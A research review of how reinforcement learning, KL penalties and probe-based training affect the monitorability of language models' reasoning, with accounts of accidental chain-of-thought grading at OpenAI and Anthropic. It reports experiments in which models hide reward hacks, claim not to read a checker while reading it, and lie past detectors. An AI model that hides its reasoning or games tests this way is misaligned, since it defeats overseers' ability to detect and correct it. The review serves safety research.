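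An earlier study by the same group, *Research note optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT*, shows this spillover in a small open model, Qwen3-4B. In one puzzle, the model had to work out which objects would set off a detector, and the researchers penalised the word "detector" in its output. In some runs, the word disappeared from the reasoning too. The model could have used other words for the same thing, so this result alone is weak evidence of hidden intentions.

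Another experiment came closer to reward hacking. The model had to submit an answer to a checking program, but the researchers had altered the answer the program accepted so that honest work could never produce it. The model could pass only by changing the program or by reading the answer from it, where it was stored as GROUND_TRUTH. When the researchers penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the output, the phrase almost vanished from the reasoning, but the model passed as often as before.

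They then replaced the banned phrase with a judge, GPT-4.1-mini, which penalised the model whenever its output mentioned reading the program. The model wrote less about this in both its reasoning and its output. In most attempts, it claimed it couldn't read the program but read it in the same turn. The pass rate was 11 percentage points lower than without the penalty, possibly because hiding the hack made it harder to carry out. But one of the researchers later reported that a run four times as long passed 87% of the time, up from an average of 82.6% in the shorter runs, so at least part of the drop was temporary.

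The note also tests a remedy called Mind+Face, in which one model writes the reasoning and a second writes the output. The two share no weights, so generalisation from the output to the reasoning can't occur. In the detector puzzle, this sometimes preserved the word in the reasoning, but results varied greatly between runs. That would be consistent with the second mechanism still operating, because the reward for the second model's output also trains the first.

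A comment under the research note proposes addressing the second mechanism by changing the update. The reward is the sum of a task-completion score and a penalty on the output. If the penalty multiplied only ∇ log π(o | c), it would no longer directly favour some kinds of reasoning over others, while the task score would still train both the reasoning and the output. The ICLR paper introduces two mitigations for the two mechanisms and reports a better combination of monitorability and task performance than regular training achieves.

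### Uninformative reasoning without a monitor

Reasoning can also become uninformative without any penalty, when the reward is wrong. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open models on three tasks in which the reward contradicted the prompt. In the first, the prompt set a word limit and the model earned reward only for exceeding it. In the second, the model compared two responses that people had rated equally good, and it earned reward for choosing the one from Google's Gemini. In the third, the model earned reward only if its program passed some tests and failed others.

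The trained models hacked in 87% of their answers on average, while control models with a correct reward did so in 5%. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks. Some outputs were three times the length limit, even though the reasoning before them was mainly about staying within it. In some of the coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

Yan and Hewitt score a monitor by multiplying its true positive rate by its true negative rate. Guessing by coin flip would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The real monitor averaged 0.17 when the task was to identify which reward a model had been trained on.

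These rewards oppose what the prompt asks for, which makes them more perverse than most real mistakes. But when Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, so that nothing contradicted the reward, the average scores were no better. The models still wrote mostly about the request, and they didn't need to discuss the habit that earned the reward.

Their remedy makes the model write about the reward. After a first training run, a second model compares high-scoring and low-scoring answers and guesses what the reward favours. Training then restarts with this guess in the prompt for half of the sampled answers, but the updates teach the model to produce those answers without the guess. The monitor's true positive rate rose from 18% to 85%. The models still hacked in 79% of their answers, so the method makes the hacking easier to detect but does little to stop it. It also caused more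 false alarms about correctly trained models, especially on the response-comparison task.

Ordinary training doesn't always have this effect. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, tested several of the most advanced models of 2025 and found that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced how much a monitor could learn from their reasoning. Their tests did detect a decline in models they had trained with direct pressure on the reasoning. Rewards in ordinary training probably agree with the prompt much more often than Yan and Hewitt's did, which could explain the difference from Yan and Hewitt's results.

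The finding may not hold for newer models. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary from September 2026, monitoring the reasoning works substantially less well on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra than on an earlier model, Sol. OpenAI attributes this to Astra's greater capability and says it put no direct pressure on the reasoning.

### A KL penalty that made hacks harder to see

Developers often add a KL penalty to keep a model from exploiting flaws in a learned reward, as *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* explains. In the earlier example with lies, the penalty protected honesty by lowering the reward for answers that the reference model rarely gives. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found that a KL penalty can also make reward hacking harder to detect.

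Researchers trained open models on programming problems so hard that the models solved fewer than 2% of them at first. The prompt described three ways to cheat and prohibited them, but the reward depended on passing the tests, and the models learned to cheat anyway. With a KL penalty, Olmo 3 32B usually wrote reasoning about solving the problem and then submitted a hack, whereas without the penalty its reasoning described the hack. This pattern held across random seeds. It was weaker in Qwen 2.5 32B, whose reasoning was often unfaithful even without the penalty and almost always unfaithful with it.

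The penalty can have this effect because it covers the reasoning as well as the output:

KL(whole answer) = KL(reasoning) + average KL(output given the reasoning).

Cheating requires an unusual output, but the reward outweighs the penalty for KL divergence from the reference model. If the model can cheat without writing out a plan, unusual reasoning adds to the penalty without increasing the reward. The model can therefore cheat with the smallest penalty by writing what the reference model would have written about the problem and then submitting the hack. When the researchers applied the penalty only to the output, the share of unfaithful reasoning fell by about half, which supports this account but leaves the other half unexplained.

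The researchers also penalised the model directly when its reasoning and output didn't match. A penalty of 0.5, compared with a reward of 4 for passing the tests, made the reasoning faithful. But this again trains the reasoning against a monitor, and the same judge set the penalty and measured the improvement.

The earlier formula for the best possible policy shows when a KL penalty helps a monitor and when it doesn't. Here the reward depends only on the output o, so for any fixed output the reward term is the same whatever the reasoning c. It follows that

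π*(c | o) = π₀(c | o).

Among answers that contain a given hack, the proportion with a written plan for it is the same under the best policy as under the reference model. Suppose one in 10,000 of the reference model's answers contains a hack with a written plan, and one in 1,000 contains the same hack without one. Ten out of eleven hacks then have no written plan, and the same proportion holds under the best policy for any value of β.

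A prompt that forbids cheating probably makes open plans to cheat rare, so this may be what happened with Olmo. But real training doesn't reach the best policy, and the formula can't be used to predict what reasoning will look like without a KL penalty. Yan and Hewitt's training objective had no such penalty, and their models' reasoning was still uninformative.

The penalty still gave some protection. In the same institute's earlier experiments, models learned to hack faster when the penalty was weaker. Strengthening it may therefore reduce hacking, but may also make any remaining hacking harder to find in the reasoning.

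### Written reasoning and activations

Training against a probe that reads the model's activations also favours hacks that the probe misses, but the results for written reasoning don't transfer directly. The model outputs its written reasoning, c, so the policy gradient includes a term, ∇ log π(c), that makes each passage more or less likely. Reinforcement learning has no such term for activations, so the activations for a given text change only as a side effect, unless the developer lets gradients flow through the probe. The failure of Baker and colleagues' monitor is therefore a poor guide to how fast a probe would fail under the same reward.

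A model can also carry out a plan without mentioning it in its reasoning, as long as it doesn't need the written steps. It can't leave the plan out of its activations, because everything its later layers use has to pass through them. But as Baker and colleagues point out, researchers look at only some layers and tokens, so the part a probe reads may lack the relevant information.

After training has defeated one probe, another may succeed, as happened with race and gender. But if the reasoning no longer contains any sign of the hack, a stronger monitor can't find it there. When Yan and Hewitt replaced GPT-4.1-mini with the stronger GPT-5.6-luna as the monitor, their two scores rose by an average of only 0.09 and 0.12, and the stronger monitor caught no more hacks than the weaker one in the response-comparison task. A new monitor helps when the reasoning contains the information in a form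 that the old one couldn't interpret. Baker and colleagues give the example of reasoning in French and a monitor that can process only English.

The result about KL penalties concerns written reasoning. The penalty compares the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model assign to words, including those in the reasoning, but it does not directly limit changes in the activations. The activations could therefore change considerably while the reasoning stayed close to the reference model's.

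Written reasoning is much easier to start monitoring than activations are. The word "elephant" means about the same thing in any model's reasoning, so GPT-4o could monitor another model with only a prompt. A probe needs examples from the model it will monitor, because the direction that represents elephants in activation space differs between models. But Baker and colleagues found that reasoning monitors were less effective against simple hacks that fool a learned reward with special formatting or trigger phrases. Partly for that reason, they recommend continued work on activation monitors.

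## Preference training guided by lie detectors that read activations

Reading a model's activations could be especially useful for catching lies, because a false answer can look like a true one to the people who rate it. In *preference training*, raters compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they would choose, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters believe and prefer pleasing false answers, training makes the model produce more such answers.

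### A sycophancy probe in the reward model

An early attempt to correct a reward model with a probe dealt with sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe on a reward model's activations to give each answer t a sycophancy score S(t). They then subtracted this score from the ordinary reward R(t):

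R̂(t) = R(t) − λ · S(t).

They chose λ so that, among answers to the same prompt, the sycophancy term varied three quarters as much as the ordinary reward.

To test the new reward, the researchers asked the open model OpenChat-3.5 to comment on 300 poems. Each request had three versions, in which the user liked the poem, disliked it, or gave no opinion. The model wrote up to 32 comments per request, and the researchers kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of comments to choose from increased, the chosen comment depended more on the user's opinion under the ordinary reward and less under the new one.

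Papadatos and Freedman didn't train the model that wrote the comments, so it couldn't adapt to the probe. Picking the best of 32 comments is also mild selection, because a kind of comment that the model writes once in a thousand tries would appear among the 32 about 3% of the time.

### The DolusChat experiment

Cundy and Gleave trained the model that wrote the answers. They built DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 conversations, each with one truthful and one deceptive answer. The prompt supplies the facts, so a reader can tell whether an answer is a lie. In one conversation, the model runs inside a phone app that has recommended unsuitable content to children because of a faulty filter, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident, and the deceptive one claims that everything worked normally.

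The lie detector was a linear probe that read activations from the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B at the end of each answer. The researchers trained it on 5% of the conversations and varied its threshold to get different true positive rates. When the probe caught about 68% of lies, it wrongly flagged 0.1% of truthful answers. It wrongly flagged 1% when it caught about 91% of lies, and more than 10% when it caught over 99%.

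The detector then helped to label the other conversations. Flagged answers went to a careful, expensive rater and the rest went to a cheap rater who preferred lies. Cundy and Gleave simulated both raters, using the rewards from the earlier calculation: 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. The chance that a lie with reward R beats the truth is

P = e^R / (e^R + e^1),

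which comes to 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one.

They used the detector nowhere else in the training. They fine-tuned the model on the winning answers to get a reference model, then trained it further with either *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) or DPO. In GRPO, the model writes eight answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. A KL penalty keeps the model close to the reference. DPO, the method that made GPT-2 less toxic, trains the model directly on the labelled pairs.

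The table shows how often three of the trained models lied on 100 test prompts. GPT-4o judged the answers, and it had agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

| Algorithm | Detector's true positive rate | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The original Llama model lied in 22% of its answers, so training with the best detector made it more honest. Under GRPO, lying jumped above 85% once the detector's true positive rate fell below about 70 to 75%. Under DPO, lying rose gradually as the detector got worse, but stayed below 25% for realistic detectors.

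### Exploration and the KL penalty

If the detector catches a share t of the lies, the lie wins

0.12t + 0.73(1 − t)

of the comparisons. This is less than half whenever t is above 38%. With the 57% detector, the truth won 62% of the comparisons, yet the GRPO model lied in 93% of its answers. It had evidently learned something more specific than which kind of answer usually wins, namely which lies win.

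Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference between the algorithms to how much each one explores. GRPO scores each of the eight answers the model generates, so training can pick out the lies that score well. DPO has only one fixed pair of answers per prompt, which makes it hard to separate the features that fool the detector from everything else in the text. The DPO models lied at rates much closer to the share of comparisons that lies won. With the 82% detector, that share was 23%, and the model lied 15% of the time.

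A better reward model made GRPO more likely to produce a model that lies. In one experiment, the reward model was trained on the exact rewards instead of the raters' noisy choices. When the detector's true positive rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of undetected lies that this reward model recognised rose only from 35% to 55%, but the trained model's rate of lying rose from about 25% to 90%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the increase in recognised lies alone could cause such a large increase in lying, but the formula for the best possible policy suggests that it might. At β = 0.1, their usual setting, an extra 0.5 of reward multiplies an answer's odds by e⁵, or about 150, so a modest improvement in the reward model can have a very large effect on the trained model.

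The strength of the KL penalty, β, mattered most when the detector was mediocre. When the detector's true positive rate was about 68%, around 90% of answers were undetected lies if β was below 0.05, but a strong enough penalty brought lying close to zero. When the rate was about 91%, changing β had much less effect, probably because the reward model had been trained on too few undetected lies to learn to favour them. Under the weakest penalties, the answers became so formulaic that a developer would notice something was wrong. With the 91% detector, DPO models lied in fewer than 10% of their answers at every β tested.

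### Deceptive text and the original model's activations

In all these experiments, the detector read the original Llama model's activations, so the trained model could lower the detector's score only by writing different text. The study therefore shows that training can produce outputs that evade a detector, but not that it can produce obfuscated activations. The 93% figure doesn't measure how well a probe would work on the trained model's own activations.

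Almost all the lies from the model trained with the 57% detector scored below the threshold used in training, but many still scored well above truthful answers. A developer could have caught those lies by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) cites earlier research in which models trained to avoid activation probes learned to change their activations to avoid some kinds of probe but not others.

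### From 1 billion to 405 billion weights

A larger model might be easier to read with a probe, but its reward model might also be better at learning which lies succeed. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama models of 1 to 405 billion weights and Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion, using another reinforcement learning algorithm similar to GRPO. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. The Qwen3 models showed the same trend, with more noise, when the detector's true positive rate was high.

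The 2025 study found no clear trend with size, but it trained only models of 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, and its results varied a lot. It also used the same β for every size, which lets some models move further from their reference than others. Hollinsworth and colleagues instead adjusted β during training to keep the KL divergence near 0.15. They saw a similar trend with a fixed β, so their wider range of sizes is the more likely reason they found a trend.

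A divergence of 0.15 is a tight limit. If 1% of the reference model's answers are undetected lies, training can raise that share to at most about 10% before the divergence for whole answers exceeds 0.15. The results may therefore be too optimistic for developers who let a model change much more.

The fall from 34% to 14% is also weaker evidence for the detector than it seems, because larger models were more honest to begin with. Before this training, the smallest models lied in around 80% of their answers and the largest in under 20%, so 14% is at best a modest improvement for the largest model. Statistically, the reference model's honesty and the reward model's preference for undetected lies contributed about equally to the final rate in most of the experiments. When the detector caught 80% of lies or fewer, larger reward models favoured undetected lies more strongly, as the researchers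 had feared, but the larger models' initial honesty outweighed this.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also used the original model's activations to detect lies. As a check, they trained a new probe on the activations of the trained 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models and used it to score their answers. The rates of undetected lying were the same, so using the original model's activations had not distorted the results. However, the new probe learned from the same kind of prepared examples as the old one. Training it on lies that the old detector had missed would have been a harder test, closer to the one in which new classifiers recovered race and gender from tweets.

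### Expensive raters and false alarms

The detector is meant to save money on careful raters. But half the answers in DolusChat are lies, so a good detector still sends nearly half of all answers for review. Cundy and Gleave therefore tried a cheaper scheme that rejects every flagged answer without review. With a detector that caught 80% of lies, this would save 48,600 reviews in a set of 120,000 answers. It worked about as well as reviewing flagged answers until the detector caught 90 to 100% of lies. Lying then increased again, perhaps because the false alarms gave the reward model extra information about the detector.

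Hollinsworth and colleagues did not see that increase. In one test of the cheaper scheme, the detector wrongly flagged about half of all truthful answers, yet the trained models lied no more than under the full scheme. This may be because the detector didn't flag the most plainly honest answers, so they kept a higher average reward than doubtful ones, but the researchers haven't tested this explanation.

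Detectors trained on data other than DolusChat raised many more false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared detectors that each caught 90% of the lies in DolusChat. The one trained on DolusChat wrongly flagged 0.3% of truthful answers for Llama and 1.9% for Qwen. Detectors trained on MASK, a set of 1,000 situations that pressure a model to lie, wrongly flagged 3.7% for Llama and 43 to 67% for Qwen. A detector trained on simple true and false statements wrongly flagged 14% for Llama.

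The models trained with these detectors were about as honest as before, so the main drawback was the higher cost of rating answers. At a false alarm rate of 67%, a developer would have to send nearly four fifths of all the answers in DolusChat to the expensive rater. Detectors trained on answers by commercial models also flagged more than half of the 8-billion-parameter model's own truthful answers when set to catch nearly all its lies. A developer who trains a model on its own answers therefore needs a detector trained on such answers too.

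### Lies that nobody asked for

Most of the lies in these studies were produced on request. When Hollinsworth and colleagues collected lies from the models themselves, they usually had to add an instruction to deceive. Only 271 of the 2,979 deceptive test answers from the 8-billion-parameter model came without one. The probe scored an instructed lie higher than the truthful answer to the same prompt at least 90% of the time. For uninstructed lies, it did so only 53 to 72% of the time, where chance is 50%. At its usual threshold, it flagged 9% of the uninstructed lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from the 70-billion-parameter model.

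This is a serious weakness, because unprompted lies are the ones a developer most wants to catch. By the earlier reward calculation, a lie that the detector catches 9% of the time gets an average reward of 1.73, compared with 1 for the truth. The unprompted lies were subtler, though, and some may barely count as lies. In one example, the answer labelled deceptive disclosed a security failure in nearly the same words as the truthful answer.

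Subtle lies also make the results harder to measure. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave GPT-4o stricter instructions for identifying lies than the 2025 study had, so that it also counted misleading omissions. In one example, a curator asks whether a museum's collection is ready for a gala, and the model talks cheerfully about the preparations without mentioning that a prized vase is probably a forgery. In the same 200 answers from a model trained with a detector that caught 70% of lies, GPT-4o labeled 57.5% as lies under the old instructions and 74% under the new ones. A person reviewed the 33 answers on which the labels differed and agreed with the new label in 28 of them, so the 2025 study probably missed some lies of this kind.

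### Rewards and direct penalties

Other researchers have since used probes in training with some success, mostly by letting the probe score or select answers. Wehner and Fritz trained the small model Gemma 3 1B to reply less abusively to toxic comments. The model wrote five replies to each comment, a probe picked the least and most toxic, and the researchers used DPO to train the model to prefer the least toxic one. Toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, compared with 11% when an ordinary text classifier picked the pairs. After training with the probe, newly trained probes could still rank a toxic reply above a harmless one 93% of the time, compared with 77% after training with the text classifier.

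Wehner and Fritz also tried adding the probe's score directly to the loss while fine-tuning the model on toxic text. The share of toxic replies rose to 38% without this penalty and to 35% with it. They ran each experiment once and tested it on 100 prompts, so the difference is three replies, and even the drop from 23% to 14% could partly be luck.

Qu made a similar comparison with reward hacking in code and ran every condition three times. When a linear probe's score was part of the reward, hacking stayed near zero in all three runs, and the model passed more held-out tests without hacking. When the probe's score was a direct penalty in the loss, hacking eventually returned in every run. Qu's own monitor did better as a direct penalty, and one version held hacking near zero in two of three runs. But by step 720, none of the monitors used as direct penalties could flag hacking at their original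 thresholds, even in the runs with little hacking.

Probes can also be used to reward a model for correcting itself. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used them to reduce false claims by Gemma 3 12B. When one probe flagged a claim as probably false, the model had to keep, withdraw or correct it, and another probe scored the result. The scoring probes read activations from a frozen copy of the original model, as in the DolusChat experiments. These probes were trained on verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web.

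With the whole system running, Gemma made 58% fewer false claims. Training accounted for only 10 of those 58 percentage points, and the rest came from inserting corrections into the model's answers as it wrote. The gain from training doesn't seem to come from vagueness, because the number of checkable claims per answer stayed at about 63. The scoring probes also picked equally good corrections when applied to the trained model's activations, so the training had not made them useless.

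### Training models to be less sycophantic

Two studies from November 2026 also dealt with sycophancy, but they changed the weights of the model that gives the answers. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3 7B, which becomes much more sycophantic during DPO. Filtering the data barely helps, because fewer than 1% of the training answers look sycophantic. The preferred answers mostly come from a large model and the rejected ones from a small model. The large model is over ten times as sycophantic as the small one, and OLMo seems to learn sycophancy from the contrast between their answers.

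Fel's team, from the interpretability company Goodfire, found a direction in OLMo's activations that represents sycophancy. They then trained the model with the loss

L = L_DPO + λ · (average of ν²),

where ν estimates how much that direction contributes to the model's preference for one answer over another. The penalty allows the model to represent sycophancy, as long as this doesn't affect which answer it prefers. That gives training less reason to hide the signal than a penalty on the signal itself would.

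To measure sycophancy, they had a user object to the model's answer to a factual question and counted how often the model gave in. With the penalty, sycophancy stayed close to its level before DPO, and the model still gained nearly all of DPO's improvement on general benchmarks. The method also worked in models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. The original direction became slightly worse at detecting sycophancy, but a newly fitted linear probe detected it perfectly throughout training. The main test measured the model's behavior directly, so a probe that had stopped working couldn't explain the sycophancy result.

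In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions in which the patient suggests a diagnosis. Half of the suggestions were wrong, but the model received half the full reward for agreeing with a wrong one. Subtracting a penalty whenever a probe flagged an answer did not reduce sycophancy. The researchers then lowered the probe's threshold so that it flagged more answers, replaced some hard questions with easier ones, and dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. Sycophancy fell by 22.4 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the faulty reward, and performance fell by only 1.2 points.

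The same approach was much less effective in a task where the model wrote biographies and earned reward for detail even when it invented facts. The probe caught only about 30% of the cases of reward hacking that emerged during training, so dropping the flagged answers left most of them in place.

Wong and colleagues also tested the effect of random errors directly in a coding task, simulating monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time prevented reward hacking at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was the same or higher. This agrees with the earlier calculation for a detector that misses lies at random.

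## Released models whose reasoning was graded by accident

In the experiments described so far, researchers deliberately trained models against detectors. OpenAI and Anthropic have done something similar to released models by mistake, when training errors exposed the models' chains of thought to the programs that set the reward. These models are more capable than those used in most experiments, but for most of them there is no matching model trained the same way without the error.

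### OpenAI's graders

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had read the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, during reinforcement learning. A grader is a language model that scores a transcript of another model's work, and the score helps set the reward. OpenAI found the problem by building a system that automatically detects such grading and running it on past training runs. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, read an early draft of OpenAI's report and published *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. According to the review, the affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's trajectories (complete attempts at a task).

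The pressure on the reasoning was probably much weaker than in the controlled experiment by Baker and colleagues, where a flagged agent lost its whole reward. OpenAI's graders could read the reasoning, but the reasoning didn't necessarily affect their scores. To find out if it had, OpenAI compared a grader that could read the reasoning with one that couldn't. They agreed about as often as two graders with slightly different prompts, neither of which could read it.

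OpenAI also tracked a *monitorability score* through the affected stages of training, and the score stayed fairly constant. For GPT-5.4 Instant, another affected model, OpenAI reran the training and found the score unchanged. It did not rerun the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

The score comes from Guan and colleagues, who designed three kinds of test. In an intervention test, researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can detect from the reasoning that the change affected the answer. In a process test, the monitor has to identify how the model reached its answer. In an outcome-property test, it has to predict whether the output has some property, such as containing a reward hack. The score is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate, a metric Yan and Hewitt also used.

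Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI that the grading had probably done little harm. In its review, Redwood estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the news had caused about deploying these models. The score would have fallen sharply if the grading had made the reasoning as uninformative as it became in Baker and colleagues' experiment.

### Rare admissions and an average score

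The remaining concern is that the grading may have had effects too narrow to change the score. Redwood Research describes a hypothetical case in which GPT-5.4 Thinking mentions a misaligned goal of seeking power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowers the reward only in those. That would be 15 in every million trajectories overall. (Redwood's review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The model could learn to stop mentioning such goals in its reasoning without changing the rest of it.

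The fact that admissions are rare doesn't protect them. If p is the share of answers that contain an admission, and R₁ and R₀ are the average rewards with and without one, the replicator equation can be rewritten as

d/dt ln(p/(1 − p)) = R₁ − R₀.

A given amount of training therefore reduces the odds of an admission by the same proportion, whether admissions start at one in ten or one in a thousand. Real training can penalise only the admissions that the model writes, but at a starting rate of one in a thousand, a million affected trajectories would contain about a thousand of them.

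An average score is a poor way to detect this loss. The tests may include no case in which the model would have mentioned such a goal, and then the loss can't affect the score. Suppose the tests are perfectly representative, a monitor gets 80% of them right, and the training removes the evidence from one transcript in a thousand. The monitor's accuracy falls to 79.9% at worst. To distinguish that drop from chance at two standard errors, OpenAI would need about 1.3 million test transcripts from each version of the model.

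Searching directly for admissions would take far fewer transcripts. If 0.1% of transcripts from before the grading contained an admission, a sample of 5,000 would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one. A search of later transcripts could then show whether the admissions had disappeared. Redwood Research thinks OpenAI's staff, or models that look for anomalies, may already have read enough transcripts to notice admissions at this rate, but OpenAI has published no evidence that they have. A search also requires knowing what to look for. If the admissions disappeared, the training might have removed the goal itself or only the mention of it.

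OpenAI's comparison of graders leaves room for a small effect too. If rewording a grader's prompt changes 3% of its scores, nobody could distinguish an extra 1% caused by access to the reasoning. The review supposes that the whole training run might have involved ten trillion tokens. The reasoning could then have decided the score for

1% × 1.5% × 10 trillion = 1.5 billion tokens.

That may be more training than almost any published study has used to measure how quickly reinforcement learning damages monitorability. The estimate assumes that a slight influence on many scores changes a model as much as a decisive influence on proportionately fewer. This is true of the simplest policy gradient methods at low learning rates, but may not be true of OpenAI's training.

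OpenAI ran experiments on how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one used more graded samples than the training of any of the affected models, and the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change substantially. Redwood Research finds this convincing for those properties. But the experiments didn't test whether grading makes a model stop occasionally mentioning misaligned goals, which might happen much faster than a change in tone.

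The review estimates perhaps a 3% chance that the grading suppressed mentions of such goals or of something similarly worrying. Even then, the model would probably still reveal a harmful action in its reasoning while planning it. Developers would mainly have lost evidence that the model had the goal, and a later model trained on its outputs might acquire the goal unnoticed. Some of the evidence depends on trusting OpenAI, which keeps the size of its training runs secret for commercial reasons. Redwood Research says the published evidence would not convince someone who assumed OpenAI had reported selectively.

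### Three incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic had disclosed a larger exposure a month earlier. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, it reported that a technical error had let reward code read the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks were office work, using a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

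The 8% and OpenAI's 1.5% measure how often the reasoning was exposed, so they don't show which company's models came under more pressure. A program that checks a number in a spreadsheet might ignore the reasoning even if it receives it. But the reasoning could easily influence a preference model, which scores answers by how good they seem. Anthropic says some of the affected code used preference models.

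Anthropic discusses the error in a section on contamination and "Goodharting". Training directly on an evaluation, or repeatedly adjusting the training until the results look better, can make those results misleading. Supervising the chain of thought could also distort evaluations that look nothing like the training tasks. Anthropic thinks the risk that this happened to its alignment evaluations is low. But it doesn't know how much the error affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, and considers it plausible that the model became better at keeping secrets or at reasoning without writing its thoughts down.

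Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview's reasoning has a hidden meaning by replacing it with a paraphrase. The model solved mathematics problems just as well, so its reasoning in mathematics doesn't seem to depend on a code that only the model can read. This isn't evidence against the loss that Redwood Research worries about, because paraphrasing the reasoning can't recover what the model left out.

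Redwood Research responded with *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, which counts three incidents. In the first, Claude Opus 4's reasoning was exposed to the reward because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this. In the second, a separate error exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples in the training of Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. The third was the error that affected 8% of episodes. Redwood Research argues that a company that can't reliably keep reasoning out of the reward may make similar mistakes with more dangerous models, and then misjudge how safe they are.

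The largest error should have been easy to catch. Redwood Research suggests inspecting 100 random samples of exactly what the reward code receives. If 8% of all inputs contain reasoning, the chance that none of the 100 samples contains any is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would find the smaller error at most 1% of the time. A better test for rare faults is to alter the reasoning in many transcripts, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the reward changes. Redwood Research guesses that a few hours of work would have revealed the problem in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and that a reliable process would have taken a couple of weeks to build.

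The same article praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its own models' reasoning out of the reward. Soon afterwards, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded that reasoning, so even specialists who follow these companies closely couldn't tell this from the models' behaviour.

### Other reasons for less visible reasoning

A model may write down less of its reasoning even if nothing grades that reasoning. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes reasoning a model writes out of necessity from reasoning it writes out of propensity. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can take before producing the next token. A task that needs more steps forces the model to write intermediate results and read them back. On an easier task, the model writes out its reasoning only from habit, and training can change that habit without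 making the model worse at the task. Redwood Research thinks training against the chain of thought mostly affects this habit.

As models improve, they can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so more of their written reasoning becomes optional. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that models reason better without a chain of thought if pretraining gave them lower perplexity, meaning that they predict text better. Some changes in architecture have the same effect. draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. Pretraining involves no grader and no reward, so this decline in monitorability would occur even if a developer never made the mistakes described above.

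Wang, Low and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make a model better at controlling what its reasoning contains. OpenAI had reported in March 2026 that this ability increased with model size but decreased with more training after pretraining. The effect of reinforcement learning therefore seems to depend on the model or the training, so it is hard to predict what an affected model's reasoning would have been like without the grading.

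The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a similar decline in its tests of new models. In May 2026, AISI listed more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. One AISI test measures the hardest mathematics problems a model can solve without written working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, AISI warned when it first tested the model that its training data might have included some of the problems, so the true increase could be smaller.

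Mills (2026) reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI says Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and that this was not intentional. OpenAI attributes Astra's lower monitorability to greater capability rather than to pressure on its reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* says this probably doesn't explain all of it, because monitorability fell more than earlier trends would predict. One suggested contributor is recurrent depth, a design that passes activations through the same layers more than once, which allows more reasoning steps that aren't written out. OpenAI says Astra uses little recurrent depth and that the effect on monitorability is minimal.

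If OpenAI is right, monitorability can fall sharply even when the reasoning isn't graded. According to the commentary, Claude models used to have much more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's models, possibly because of Anthropic's errors, but Astra has now caught up. The earlier difference between the companies' models was therefore weak evidence that the errors had done harm.

Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that interpretability tools showed that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing but didn't write this down. This finding is also ambiguous, because the model could have learned from graders to leave out such remarks, or it could have recognised a test without needing to write anything.

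### Estimates without an untreated model

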